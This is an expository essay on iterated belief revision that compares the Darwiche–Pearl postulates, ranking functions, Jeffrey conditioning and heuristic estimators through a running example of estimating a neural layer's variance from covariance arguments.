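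Darwiche and Pearl proved that, for any operator that satisfies the AGM postulates, each of the four is equivalent to the condition beside it. C1 shows how the proof works. Given any two p-worlds, let q be a sentence that is true in those two worlds and nowhere else. (Such a sentence always exists if there are finitely many worlds.) The reasoner's beliefs after learning q would show which of the two worlds she finds more plausible, or that they tie. Because q implies p, C1 requires those beliefs to be the same whether or not she has already learned p, so learning p cannot have changed the order of the two worlds. Conversely, if learning p leaves the order of the p-worlds unchanged, then for any q that implies p, the most plausible q-worlds are the same before and after she learns p, and so are the beliefs she would hold after learning q.

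Under the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, when a reasoner revises an ordering by p, the p-worlds and the not-p-worlds each keep their internal order, and the p-worlds can move forward relative to the not-p-worlds but never back. AGM also requires the most plausible p-worlds to end up at the front. The reasoner can choose how far the remaining p-worlds move.

Booth and Chandler show in *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision* that when a reasoner learns p and then q, the postulates leave open only whether she ends up believing p, rejecting it or undecided about it. If she still believes p, she believes exactly what she would have believed on learning "p and q" at once. If she rejects p, she believes what she would have believed on learning q alone. If she is undecided about p, she believes what those two belief sets have in common.

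The Darwiche–Pearl postulates remain the usual starting point for work on repeated revision. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) studies them for groups of agents, who also have beliefs about each other's beliefs. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) applies them to learning, which it models as a series of intermediate belief sets, each closer to the final one. There the learning system revises its own beliefs, whereas the engineer is an outsider who revises her beliefs about such a system.

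### Four ways to reorder the worlds

The following procedures all satisfy the AGM postulates and C1 to C4. Each explains how to revise by p.

- Natural revision. Find the most plausible p-worlds and move them to the front. Leave the order of all the other worlds as it was.
- Restrained revision. Wherever a p-world ties with a not-p-world, put the p-world ahead. Then find the most plausible p-worlds, move them to the front and leave the rest in order.
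- Lexicographic revision. Put every p-world ahead of every not-p-world. Keep the old order within each group.
- Darwiche and Pearl's rank-based operator. Give each world a rank, a whole number that measures how strongly the reasoner disbelieves it, with 0 for worlds she does not disbelieve. Find the lowest rank of any p-world and subtract it from the rank of every p-world, so that the best of them drop to 0. Add 1 to the rank of every not-p-world.

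If κ(w) is the old rank of world w and κ(p) is the lowest rank of any p-world, the rank-based operator gives w the new rank

κ(w) − κ(p) if p is true in w, and κ(w) + 1 if p is false in w.

Jin and Thielscher replace the 1 with an adjustable number m that represents the strength of the evidence. They prove that each time the reasoner learns p, her belief in it becomes exactly m ranks firmer.

Natural revision goes back to Boutilier's *Sequences of Revisions* (1992). It is attractive because it changes as few conditional beliefs as AGM allows. *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (2023) traces it to two principles: an agent should change its mind as little as possible, and it should believe whatever nothing contradicts. Lexicographic revision, which Nayak introduced, by contrast makes as many changes to the ordering as the postulates permit.

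*Iterated belief revision* (2025) explains the difference in terms of trust. With natural revision, the reasoner trusts the new information only in the situations she currently finds most believable. With lexicographic revision, she trusts it in every situation. With restrained revision, she trusts it fully in the most believable situations and elsewhere only enough to break ties.

### Two correlated pairs

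Suppose an observer presumes that neither pair of units is correlated. She would find either correlation surprising, and both together even more surprising. So the world where neither p nor q is true has rank 0, the two worlds where exactly one is true have rank 1, and the world where both are true has rank 2.

The table shows each world's position after she learns p, where 0 is the most plausible. In the last row, the positions are ranks, and two worlds tie. The last two columns show her beliefs after a second input.

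| Operator | Neither | Only p | Only q | Both | Beliefs after p, then q | Beliefs after q, then p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | q, not p | p, not q |
| Restrained | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | q, not p | p, not q |
| Lexicographic | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | p and q | p and q |
| Rank-based | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | p and q | p and q |

With natural revision, learning p brings "only p" to the front but leaves "only q" ahead of "both". When she then learns q, "only q" is the most plausible world left, and she stops believing p. Restrained revision gives the same result. It also breaks the tie between "only p" and "only q", but "only p" moves to the front anyway.

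Lexicographic revision moves "both" ahead of "neither" and "only q", because p is true in "both" and false in the other two. The rank-based operator reduces the rank of "both" from 2 to 1 and increases the rank of "only q" from 1 to 2. Under either operator, "both" becomes the most plausible world in which q is true, so she still believes p after learning q.

The postulates permit both outcomes. They also permit an operator that leaves "both" and "only q" tied, so that she ends up undecided about p.

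The engineer faces the same choice, because she ranks worlds by how many of her presumptions fail. All four operators raise her estimate from 3 to 4 when she accepts argument a. When argument b arrives, natural and restrained revision make her forget the 0.5, and her estimate falls to 2.2. After argument c it falls to 1.8, an estimate that takes only c into account. With lexicographic revision or the rank-based operator, her estimate falls from 4 to 3.2 after b and to 2 after c, which is the correct variance if all three calculations are right. If b had come before a, natural revision would have left her estimate at 4 instead of 2.2, and the alarm would have gone off.

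### The Independence postulate

Darwiche and Pearl gave their own counterexample to natural revision. We see a strange animal that appears to be a bird. As it comes closer, we see it is red, so we believe it is a red bird. Then an expert examines it and tells us it isn't a bird. We have no reason to doubt that it is red, but natural revision makes us give up that belief.

At first we believed that the animal was a bird and had no opinion about its color, so the red and non-red worlds were equally plausible, both among birds and among other animals. When we saw that it was red, natural revision made the red-bird world the most plausible but left red and non-red tied among the other animals. So when the expert told us that it was not a bird, we no longer believed that it was red. C1 to C4 permit this because they protect the conditional beliefs a reasoner already has but never require her to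 acquire a new one, such as "it is red even if it is not a bird".

Jin and Thielscher call this the problem of implicit dependence. Natural revision gives new information the lowest degree of belief, so the new belief depends on everything else the reasoner believes. As soon as an input contradicts any of her beliefs, the information she has just acquired goes too. Their remedy is the postulate of Independence, which Booth and Meyer also proposed, separately, under the name (P):

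If ¬p ∉ Bel(E\*q), then p ∈ Bel(E\*p\*q).

If learning q alone would not make an agent reject p, then she must still believe p after learning p and then q. The matching condition on the ordering is that a p-world that was at least as plausible as a not-p-world becomes strictly more plausible than it after she learns p. This breaks the tie between red and non-red animals that aren't birds, so she still believes that the animal is red.

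Independence implies C3 and C4, so it can replace both. It excludes natural revision but allows the other three operators. Booth and Meyer call an operator admissible if it satisfies Independence, C1, C2 and the AGM postulates with their stronger form of Extensionality. Among admissible operators, restrained revision makes the fewest changes and lexicographic revision the most.

However, Independence does not help the engineer. It protects argument a only if a's conclusion is consistent with what she would believe after hearing b alone. After hearing b alone, she would still presume that Cov(h1,h2) is 0, which contradicts a. Restrained revision satisfies Independence and still leaves her estimate at 2.2.

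Booth and Meyer say that two inputs counteract if learning either one alone would make the reasoner reject the other. Suppose she learns p and then q, and uses restrained revision. If p and q counteract, she ends up with the beliefs she would have had on learning only q. Otherwise, she ends up with those she would have had on learning "p and q". Under the presumption of independence, any two arguments about different pairs of units counteract, even when both are correct, because someone who hears only one argument presumes that the other pair's covariance is 0.

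She could avoid this by treating all departures from her presumptions as equally implausible, so that "both" has the same rank as "only p" and "only q". The arguments would then no longer counteract each other, but after argument a she would have no opinion about the other two covariances, and therefore no estimate of 4.

She needs a stronger postulate, which Nayak and colleagues call Recalcitrance. It requires her to keep believing p after learning p and then q, whatever she believed before, as long as p and q are consistent. Lexicographic revision is the only operator that satisfies Recalcitrance together with C1, C2 and the AGM postulates.

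Nayak and colleagues defend it with a case that has the same structure as the table. Someone believes that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety sings, but sees no strong connection between the two. She learns that Tweety is not a bird, and then that Tweety does not sing. Nayak and colleagues consider it only reasonable for her to believe both reports. Jin and Thielscher reply that she might have been very sure from the start that if Tweety does not sing, it is a bird. She could then reasonably go back to believing that Tweety is a bird.

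Booth and Meyer's counterexample to Recalcitrance is more persuasive. In a wildlife park, we clearly see a red creature but can't tell whether it is a bird. A local tells us that, since it is red, it is a bird, and we believe him. The creature then comes closer and is plainly not a bird. Recalcitrance requires us to keep the local's rule and so conclude that the creature isn't red. Under restrained revision, we still believe it is red and drop the rule.

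Darwiche and Pearl's murder case supports the opposite conclusion. We believe that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder. Persuasive evidence points to John, and then equally persuasive evidence points to Mary. Darwiche and Pearl think we should conclude that both were involved, and lexicographic revision gives this result. Under restrained revision, we conclude that only Mary is guilty. Darwiche and Pearl's own rank-based operator doesn't give the result they favor either. If the world where both are guilty starts at rank 1, we end up undecided about John, and if it starts higher, we conclude that he is innocent.

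The rank-based operator treats John differently from the correlation between h1 and h2 because we never disbelieved that John was guilty. When p is a surprise, κ(p) is greater than 0 and the p-worlds move further forward.

In these examples the right answer depends on how much the reasoner trusts each source and how firmly she held her earlier beliefs. The engineer's case is easier because her arguments are calculations that can all be correct together, and the beliefs they displace are presumptions she adopted for lack of anything better. Recalcitrance suits her as long as the calculations are sound. If one is mistaken, the postulate can require her to give up a well-supported belief to accommodate it.

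### The objection to C2

Almost everyone accepts C1, but C2 is controversial. Konieczny and Pino Pérez object to it with the example of an electric circuit that contains an adder and a multiplier. We know nothing about the circuit until someone tells us that both parts are working. Then we learn that the adder is not working. This gives us no reason to doubt the multiplier, but "the adder is not working" contradicts "the adder and the multiplier are both working". C2 therefore requires us to believe only what we would have believed without the first message, which leaves us with no opinion about the multiplier.

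This happens because, when we learn "p and q", the condition on the ordering requires all the worlds where that sentence is false to keep their order relative to one another. A world where only q is true therefore doesn't move up relative to a world where neither is true, even though q is half of what we learned.

The result is worse for someone who starts with presumptions. Suppose a colleague tells the engineer in a single message that Cov(h1,h2) = 0.5 and Cov(h2,h3) = −0.4, the conclusions of arguments a and b. Her estimate becomes 3.2. Then she learns that Cov(h1,h2) is actually 0. She should keep the −0.4 and arrive at 2.2, but C2 requires her to go back to presuming that Cov(h2,h3) is 0, which makes her estimate 3.

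Jin and Thielscher defend C2 partly by symmetry. If learning p does not change the order of the p-worlds, they see no reason for it to change the order of the not-p-worlds. They add that Spohn, whose work on ranks informs the rank-based operator, also holds that new evidence should only shift the p-worlds and the not-p-worlds relative to each other.

They also reply that C2 is meant for an indivisible piece of information. If we learn that the adder works and then, separately, that the multiplier works, Independence ensures that we still believe the multiplier works after hearing that the adder is broken. They regard an operator that separates the parts of a message as revising by several sentences at once, and they accept that C2 may be too strong for that.

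This reply works for the engineer's two covariances. If a and b arrive as separate inputs and she then learns that Cov(h1,h2) is 0, all four operators give her 2.2. But she has to decide what counts as one input, and the postulates don't specify this. A calculation for a layer of 256 units can produce all 32,640 covariances together. If she accepts them as a single conjunction and then corrects one figure, C2 makes her go back to presuming that the other 32,639 are 0. If she enters them one by one, she keeps the other calculated values. She therefore has to divide the results into inputs according to which conclusions could fail separately, and a conjunction does not record that.

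### What an ordering of worlds leaves out

Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision all work from the ordering of worlds alone, so two reasoners with the same ordering who receive the same inputs end up with the same beliefs. Boutilier (1995), in *Iterated Revision and Minimal Change of Conditional Beliefs*, counts this as an advantage of natural revision, because a reasoner can use what she would believe after single revisions to work out the outcome of any series "virtually", without performing it.

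Booth and Chandler argue that this reduction is a mistake. In one example, a party is far out of town, so I believe that neither Pam nor Sam will go. If I learned that one of them was going, I would still expect the other to stay home because of the distance. If I learned only that at least one was going, I couldn't say which. These beliefs give the same ordering as the table: neither goes, then exactly one, then both.

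In one version of the story, Pam and Sam have never met. I learn that Pam is going to the party and then that Sam is going, and I should believe that both will be there. In another version, I firmly believe that they dislike each other and are unlikely to attend the same party. When I learn that Pam is going and then that Sam is going, I can reasonably conclude that Pam has changed her plans. Both versions have the same ordering and the same two inputs. They differ in whether I regard Sam's attendance as evidence against Pam's.

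In Booth and Chandler's second pair of stories, I believe that the party is off. If I learn that Pam is going, I conclude that it is on and have no opinion about whether Sam is going. When I then learn that Sam is going too, they say I may suspend judgment about whether Pam is, if I think the two sometimes avoid each other. This conflicts with Vacuity, because Sam's attendance was compatible with what I already believed, so I should have added it and given up nothing. Someone who accepts AGM has to reject their verdict. The first pair of stories conflicts with neither AGM nor C1 to C4, and is the better argument.

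An epistemic state therefore has to contain more than an ordering of worlds. Booth and Chandler (2018), in *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, propose giving each world two positions, a better one used when the new input is true in that world and a worse one used when it is false. The better positions alone reproduce the current ordering. When I learn that Pam is going, I use the better position of every world where she goes and the worse position of every world where she doesn't. I then move the most plausible worlds where she goes to the front.

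Whether I still believe that Pam will go after hearing about Sam depends on whether the better position of "both go" comes before the worse position of "only Sam goes". Two people with the same current ordering can differ on this. Restrained and lexicographic revision are special cases of this method. But the paired positions determine the next ordering and not the next pairs, so the method has the same problem with a third revision that AGM had with a second.

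Ranks record the size of the gaps between worlds as well as their order. Huber's *Ranking Theory* presents them as the solution to the problem of repeated revision. In the table, "both" had rank 2, and the rank-based operator kept p. If "both" had started at rank 3, the observer would have been undecided about p, and at rank 4 or more she would have rejected it. The order of the four worlds is the same in all three cases. To know whether argument a will survive argument b, the engineer has to say how much more surprising two correlations would be than one.

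## The graded view: ranks and probabilities

On the graded view, the engineer should already have that information. She holds each belief to some degree and each argument has some strength, so she has to keep track of both when she updates.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn invented ranks after trying to use only an ordering of worlds. In *Ordinal Conditional Functions*, Spohn (1988) considered two ways to revise an ordering by p, now called lexicographic and natural revision. He rejected both because lexicographic revision treats every report as if nothing could be more certain, while natural revision treats every report as barely reliable. He concluded that no single degree of firmness suits all cases, so the reasoner has to specify how firmly she accepts each new piece of information.

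Spohn also objected that she could not undo either kind of revision. If the engineer puts all the p-worlds ahead of the others and then finds a mistake in the argument for p, her new ordering doesn't show how far the p-worlds moved, because many earlier orderings would have led to the same result. His solution was to allow gaps between worlds and treat the size of the gaps as part of the epistemic state.

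### Ranking functions

A ranking function κ gives each possible world a rank of 0 or more, like those in the rank-based operator, with at least one world at 0. Because a sentence has the lowest rank of any world in which it is true,

κ(p∨q) = min{κ(p), κ(q)}

A contradiction is true in no world, and by convention its rank is ∞. Ranks measure disbelief, so the reasoner believes p if κ(¬p) is greater than 0, and the larger κ(¬p) is, the more firmly she believes p. If p and ¬p both have rank 0, she has no opinion. They can't both have positive ranks, because at least one world has rank 0, and either p or ¬p is true in it.

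Spohn compares the worlds in a ranking function to runners in a race where a team does as well as its best runner, because a proposition takes the rank of its most plausible world. A proposition's probability is instead the sum of the probabilities of all its worlds.

The conditional rank of q given p is the rank q has if one looks only at the p-worlds and counts from the best of them:

κ(q|p) = κ(p∧q) − κ(p)

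Two matters are independent if learning about one does not change the ranks of the other. The rank of a combination is then the sum of the separate ranks, for example κ(p∧q) = κ(p) + κ(q).

With this definition, the engineer can work out how surprising two correlations should be. If she gives each correlation rank 1 and treats them as independent, two correlations have rank 2 and three have rank 3. Her earlier method of counting failed presumptions gives the same ranks. The definition also distinguishes the two stories about Pam and Sam, which had the same ordering. "Both go" has rank 2 if they have never met and a higher rank if they dislike each other.

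### Updating with a strength

Spohn's rule for learning p with firmness x is

κ′(r) = min{κ(r|p), κ(r|¬p) + x}

where κ′ is the new ranking function and r is any sentence. In terms of worlds, the p-worlds move together until the best of them is at 0, and the not-p-worlds move together until the best of them is at x. Distances within each group stay the same.

*Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Spohn 2007) shows that this rule covers all three AGM operations. A positive x gives an expansion if the reasoner has no opinion about p, and a revision if she disbelieves p. Setting x to 0 gives a contraction, because she ends up believing neither p nor ¬p. The rule also covers changes that fit none of these operations. For example, if she already believes p with firmness 5 and x is 2, she still believes p, but less firmly.

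This rule gives the engineer the same correct estimates as Darwiche and Pearl's rank-based operator. After she accepts argument a with firmness x, the best world that fits both a and b has rank 1, while the best world that fits b but not a has rank 1 + x. She therefore still accepts a after learning b, provided x is positive. The Darwiche–Pearl postulates also allowed her to forget a, but her assumption that the correlations are independent, together with a rule that preserves distances, rules this out.

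If she finds a mistake in argument a, she can also undo the update that argument led her to make. Spohn proves that she recovers her old ranks exactly if she restores the firmness with which she used to disbelieve that Cov(h1,h2) = 0.5, but she has to remember that firmness. A contraction isn't enough, because it leaves her undecided between 0 and 0.5 when she should go back to presuming 0.

### Two weak arguments

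Suppose she disbelieves p, "h1 and h2 are correlated", with rank 3. Two colleagues bring her separate reasons to suspect a correlation, each of strength 2. For each reason, she adds 2 to the rank of every not-p-world, then subtracts from all ranks the amount that brings the lowest back to 0. Huber credits this version of the rule to Prakash Shenoy.

| | κ(p) | κ(¬p) | Her opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
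| At the start | 3 | 0 | Uncorrelated |
| After one argument | 1 | 0 | Uncorrelated, but less firmly |
| After both | 0 | 1 | Correlated |

Neither argument alone would have changed her mind. An ordering of the two possibilities can't represent this, because "uncorrelated" comes first both before and after the first argument. A rule that works only from the ordering would therefore treat the second argument like the first, and she would keep presuming that the units are uncorrelated however many such arguments she heard.

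A defender of orderings could reply that the worlds should also specify which arguments exist. An ordering can then put "uncorrelated" first among the worlds with one argument and "correlated" first among the worlds with two. This works, but she has to decide in advance how every combination of arguments would affect her beliefs, and ten arguments have 1,024 combinations. If the arguments are independent, she needs only ten strengths with ranks, one for each argument.

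Huber also describes an intermediate approach, called two-dimensional belief revision, in which the input is a comparison between the new sentence and a belief the agent already holds. For example, she might learn that p should be at least as entrenched as her belief that the test script works. This gives her some control over how firmly she believes p without using numbers, but that control is limited by the other beliefs she has to compare it with.

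The argument's strength of 2 does not depend on her earlier opinion, whereas Spohn's x is the firmness of her belief after the update. To apply Spohn's rule to the first argument, she would have to work out that the argument reduces the firmness of her belief in ¬p from 3 to 1, and then update on ¬p with x = 1. Each rule can reproduce the other's results, but a colleague who wants to tell her how strong an argument is without knowing her current opinion needs Shenoy's rule.

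Huber proposes measuring strength in units of the weakest source that an agent would consider reliable at all. The agent's rank for p is the number of independent sources of this kind that would have to assert p to make her stop disbelieving it. At rank 3, three of them would leave her undecided and a fourth would convince her.

### Conditioning and Jeffrey's rule

Bayesians, who measure degrees of belief by probabilities, have a simpler rule for learning something with certainty. If e is the evidence and h is any hypothesis, the new probability of h is

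P(h|e) = P(h∧e) / P(e)

Every world in which e is false drops to probability 0, and the probabilities of the others grow by the same factor until they add up to 1.

Often the evidence is itself uncertain. Richard Jeffrey's rule, which Spohn used as his model, starts from a new probability s for e and averages the two conditional probabilities:

P′(h) = s × P(h|e) + (1 − s) × P(h|¬e)

Spohn's rule has the same form, with a minimum in place of the sum and additions in place of the multiplications. He explains the resemblance with infinitesimals, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If ε is an infinitesimal, a sentence has rank n when its probability is of the order of εⁿ. Multiplying probabilities then adds their ranks. A sum of probabilities has the lowest rank among its terms, because any terms of higher rank are negligible by comparison.

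An ordinary small number such as 0.001 gives a rough picture of this, but the picture fails when there are many presumptions. Suppose each of the 32,640 presumptions in a layer of 256 units has one chance in 1,000 of being false. The engineer should expect about 33 of them to fail. Ranks take no account of how many worlds share a rank, so the world with no failures is still the only one at rank 0, and she believes all 32,640. Probabilities do better here because small chances add up.

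Ranks work better than probabilities when someone turns out to be wrong about something she considered settled. Conditioning on evidence of probability 0 is undefined, since it would mean dividing by 0. Popper measures, which generalize probability, allow it, but Huber points out that conditioning one produces an ordinary probability function. The reasoner can therefore be surprised in this way only once, and then has the same problem that AGM had with a second revision. Spohn's 1988 theory reserves the maximal degree of disbelief for contradictions, so she can always change her mind again.

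### An estimate as an average

Even when no single value of X is certain, the engineer can estimate X by taking the mean of a probability distribution over its possible values. The mean is the sum of the values weighted by their probabilities. Because X is 3 plus twice the sum of the three covariances, its mean is 3 plus twice the sum of their means.

Suppose she thinks that Cov(h1,h2) has one of five values, with the probabilities in the second column of the table. She still assumes that the other two covariances are 0. The prior mean of Cov(h1,h2) is 0, so her estimate starts at 3, as it did under the presumption of independence.

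Argument a calculated the covariance as a sum of products of weights. This time, a colleague has looked only at the largest product and found it positive. This is weak evidence for a positive covariance, and the third column shows how likely she thinks this finding would be at each value. She multiplies the second column by the third, row by row, and divides each result by the total of the results, 0.5.

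| Cov(h1,h2) | Before | Chance of a positive largest product | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| −0.25 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The mean covariance is now 0.12, so the estimate of X is 3 + 2 × 0.12 = 3.24. The most probable covariance is still 0, so an engineer who considered only the most plausible world would have kept the estimate at 3. The probability that X is above 3.5, the alarm threshold, has risen from 10% to 18%.

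If the colleague's notes are hard to read and she is only 75% sure that the product is positive, she uses Jeffrey's rule. By symmetry, a negative product would give a mean of −0.12. The new mean is therefore 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × (−0.12) = 0.06, and her estimate is 3.12.

The distribution also handles the case that was hardest for AGM, where new information removes a presumption without supplying a number to replace it. Suppose she starts again from the second column and learns only that the covariance is positive. The covariance is then 0.25 with probability 2/3 or 0.5 with probability 1/3, so its mean is 1/3. Her estimate is about 3.67, and the alarm goes off.

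Ranks are numbers, but they measure how firmly she holds a belief and can't be used to compute a weighted average. Spohn remarks that the theory of ranking functions has no counterpart to integration, which is used to compute means. If 0.25 had a lower rank than 0.5, she would conclude that the covariance is 0.25 and ignore the larger value. If the two values had the same rank, she would have no estimate.

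### What the Darwiche–Pearl postulates keep

Conditioning on p divides the probability of every p-world by P(p). This preserves the ratio between any two p-worlds, and so their order, as C1 requires. Plain conditioning reduces the probability of every not-p-world to 0, which erases their order, but Jeffrey's rule multiplies their probabilities by a common factor, which preserves it, as C2 requires. If the input makes p more probable, the probabilities of the p-worlds all rise by one factor and those of the not-p-worlds all fall by another. A p-world that was more probable than a not-p-world, or at least as probable, therefore remains so, which gives C3 and C4.

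In this sense, the Darwiche–Pearl postulates are a qualitative version of conditioning that keeps the order of the worlds but not the ratios of their probabilities. Ranking functions satisfy the postulates for the same reason, with differences in rank in place of ratios. However, C3 and C4 can fail when an update makes p less firm than before.

An update that strengthens p breaks every tie between a p-world and a not-p-world in favor of the p-world, so it also satisfies Independence. Natural revision leaves some of those ties in place, as it did with the strange animal, so neither Spohn's rule nor Jeffrey's can reproduce it.

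C1 to C4 do not preserve the requirement that all the p-worlds move by the same amount, because an ordering does not represent amounts. They therefore allow natural and restrained revision, which can move the best p-worlds a long way and the others hardly at all.

### Where the numbers come from

The main objection to the graded view is that it needs numbers nobody has given the engineer, such as a rank of 3 for a correlation or a 70% chance of a positive product when the covariance is 0.25. The update rules don't supply them. Spohn says that the rules describe how a reasoner should adjust the rest of her beliefs once experience has changed some of them, and that the theory doesn't cover the first change. Ranks seem especially arbitrary because people are used to talking about probabilities but not about ranks.

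Hild and Spohn (2008), in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, reply that ranks can be recovered from non-numerical data, namely what a reasoner still believes after repeated contractions. Contraction works better here than revision because it has no strength parameter to choose.

The two correlations show how such a measurement works. The engineer presumes that neither p nor q is true, and each has rank 1. Someone who wants to know her rank for "both" asks her to suspend judgment about q and then about p. There are three possible results:

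- If she now has no opinion about any combination, "both" had rank 2 and she considers the correlations independent.
- If she still believes that p and q are not both true, "both" had a rank above 2 and she takes each correlation as evidence against the other.
- If she believes that q is true if p is, "both" had a rank below 2 and she takes each as evidence for the other.

To see why, suppose "both" started at 3. Suspending judgment about q lowers the two q-worlds by 1, which leaves "both" at 2 and "only q" at 0. Suspending judgment about p then lowers the two p-worlds by 1, which leaves "only p" at 0 and "both" at 1, so she still disbelieves "both".

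Hild and Spohn's general method uses such comparisons. Single contractions show which of two sentences has the higher rank, and series of contractions show which of two differences in rank is larger. Someone who can tell when two differences are equal can use one as a unit and count how many fit into a larger difference. The resulting ranks are unique except for the choice of unit, so doubling them all would fit the same contractions.

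They also list the laws that contractions must obey for this to work. One is equivalent to the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, carried over to contraction, and others go further. Path independence, for instance, applies when a reasoner disbelieves two incompatible sentences and wants to stop disbelieving both. She can give up the two disbeliefs one after the other, or she can first stop disbelieving "one or the other is true" and then give up whichever of the two disbeliefs remains. Both routes must lead to the same state.

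This answers the charge that ranks are meaningless, but the proof assumes a very rich stock of sentences, including at least six mutually incompatible sentences at every finite rank that occurs. The four combinations of p and q don't provide that many. The proof also assumes that the reasoner contracts as ranking theory says she should. Even then, the method measures only the ranks she has. If she is far too sure that the units are uncorrelated, it will measure exactly how sure she is. Huber argues separately for the rules themselves, on the grounds that a reasoner who follows them is guaranteed to keep her beliefs consistent through any finite series of experiences, but her beliefs can be consistent even if her ranks are badly chosen.

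Huber adds that where disbelief begins is partly a convention, since a threshold above 0 also gives a consistent set of beliefs. However, Raidl and Rott, in *Threshold-based belief change*, find that many AGM postulates still hold with a higher threshold but that Preservation, the half of Vacuity that forbids giving up beliefs, does not.

Bayesians can measure a person's probabilities by the bets she would accept. If the engineer would pay at most 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the covariance is 0.5, her probability for that value is 0.1. Betting also gives her a reason to follow the rules of probability. If she would pay 60 cents for a ticket on p and 60 cents for a ticket on ¬p, someone could sell her both, and she would lose 20 cents whatever happened. But like repeated contraction, betting measures an opinion without showing that it is good.

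Calibration compares opinions with results. The engineer's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims she considers 70% likely turn out to be true. She could compute many covariances exactly and count how often the largest product is positive when the covariance is close to 0.25. If it is positive 55% of the time, she should replace the 0.7 in her table with 0.55. Ranks don't correspond to frequencies, so they have no similar test.

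For random networks she may not need to count, because the rule that generated the weights determines how the covariances are distributed. Trained networks are harder because she has to decide which other networks resemble hers closely enough for their frequencies to apply, and training may have produced a kind of relation that is rare elsewhere. The Bayesian reply is therefore most convincing for random networks, which researchers already understand best.

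### Arguments that rest on the same fact

Even well-measured strengths of evidence can mislead a reasoner who adds them without checking where they come from. Huber gives the example of a parent whose first child confesses to drinking the last of the red wine. The younger child's later report that there is no red wine left makes little difference to what the parent believes.

The same thing happens if the engineer's two colleagues, each with an argument of strength 2, both rely on the same measurement. The second argument adds no evidence to the first, so their combined strength is still 2. That is too weak to overturn her belief, held with firmness 3, that the units are uncorrelated, so she should keep it. Adding the strengths would give 4 and wrongly overturn the belief.

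The strength of evidence e for p is κ(e|¬p) − κ(e|p), which is how much more surprising e would be if p were false than if p were true. The strengths of two pieces of evidence add if the two are independent given p and also given ¬p. If they depend on each other, the strength of the second has to be calculated given the first. When both report the same fact, the second is no surprise after the first, whether p is true or false, so it adds 0.

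Similarly, when she works with probabilities, she may multiply by the chances in her table once for each report only if the reports are independent given the covariance. If a second colleague tells her that the largest product is positive and she treats this as new evidence, her estimate rises from 3.24 to 3.40. A third report raises it to 3.53 and sets off the alarm, even though all three colleagues looked at the same pair of weights.

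Arguments can also partly overlap. One colleague might rely on the ten largest products and another on the twenty largest, or two might examine different weights but make the same assumption about the inputs. A Bayesian can handle this correctly if she has a joint distribution over the covariances and everything her colleagues might report, but with many arguments that distribution becomes enormous. A distribution over the covariances alone isn't enough, because it reflects the combined effect of the earlier arguments but not what they were based on. To tell whether a new argument repeats an old one, she has to go back to the old arguments.

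## The recomputation view: estimates derived from a stored set of arguments

If the engineer has to go back to the old arguments anyway, she could store only those arguments and compute each new estimate from the whole set, as the recomputation view proposes. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes such a set as a state of knowledge. The estimate is then the best guess of someone who has done only the computations in the set.

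The previous estimate and the new argument are not enough to determine the new estimate. Suppose two people both estimate the sum of the twenty square-root digits at 90. One has no arguments, and the other has two, which show that the first digit is 5 and the second is 4. Both then receive the argument that the first digit is 5. The first person's estimate rises to 90.5, while the second person's stays at 90 because she already had that argument.

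For the three hidden units, there are eight possible sets of arguments:

| Arguments in S | Calculation | G(X \| S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| a | 3 + 2 × 0.5 | 4 |
| b | 3 + 2 × (−0.4) | 2.2 |
| c | 3 + 2 × (−0.6) | 1.8 |
| a, b | 3 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) | 3.2 |
| a, c | 3 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.6) | 2.8 |
| b, c | 3 + 2 × (−0.4 − 0.6) | 1.0 |
| a, b, c | 3 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.4 − 0.6) | 2.0 |

The alarm, set at 3.5, goes off only when she has a and neither of the others.

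In this example each argument changes the estimate by a fixed amount, whatever else is in the set: a adds 1, b subtracts 0.8 and c subtracts 1.2. The engineer could keep a running total if she also listed the arguments she had counted. For other quantities a running total gives the wrong answer. Suppose A, B, C and D each have mean 0, and she wants the average of the product ABCD. One argument shows that Cov(A,B) = 1 and another that Cov(C,D) = 1. With only the first, she estimates the average of AB at 1 and the average of CD at 0, so her estimate for ABCD is 1 × 0 = 0. With only the second, it is also 0. With both, it is 1 × 1 = 1. A running total would stay at 0, because neither argument changes the estimate on its own.

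### Six standards for an estimator

The view needs a rule G that turns any set of arguments into an estimate. Christiano and colleagues propose six standards for it:

- Constants. If c is a number, G(c | S) = c.
- Linearity. For any numbers r and t, G(rX + tY | S) = r × G(X | S) + t × G(Y | S).
- Respect for proofs. Anyone who can prove that X ≥ 0 can turn the proof into an argument π such that G(X | S) ≥ 0 for every set S that contains π.
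- Indifference to irrelevant arguments. If π has no bearing on X, adding it to S does not change G(X | S).
- Invariance to repetition and rearrangement. Giving the same arguments in another order, or giving some of them twice, does not change the estimate.
- Presumption of independence. If nothing in S is a reason to think that X and Y are related, G(XY | S) = G(X | S) × G(Y | S).

The fourth and sixth standards are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related. The fifth is built into the notation G(X | S), since S is a set, which has no order and contains each member only once.

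The engineer's starting estimate of 3 follows from these standards. By linearity, she can estimate each term in the formula for X separately. The three variances are each known to be 1, so they contribute 3. Each covariance is the average of a product of two units, which she estimates under the presumption of independence as the product of their averages, 0 × 0 = 0.

The standard for constants covers only numbers already written out. An estimator must return 2 for "2", but it doesn't have to return 4 for "2 × 2" until an argument does the multiplication.

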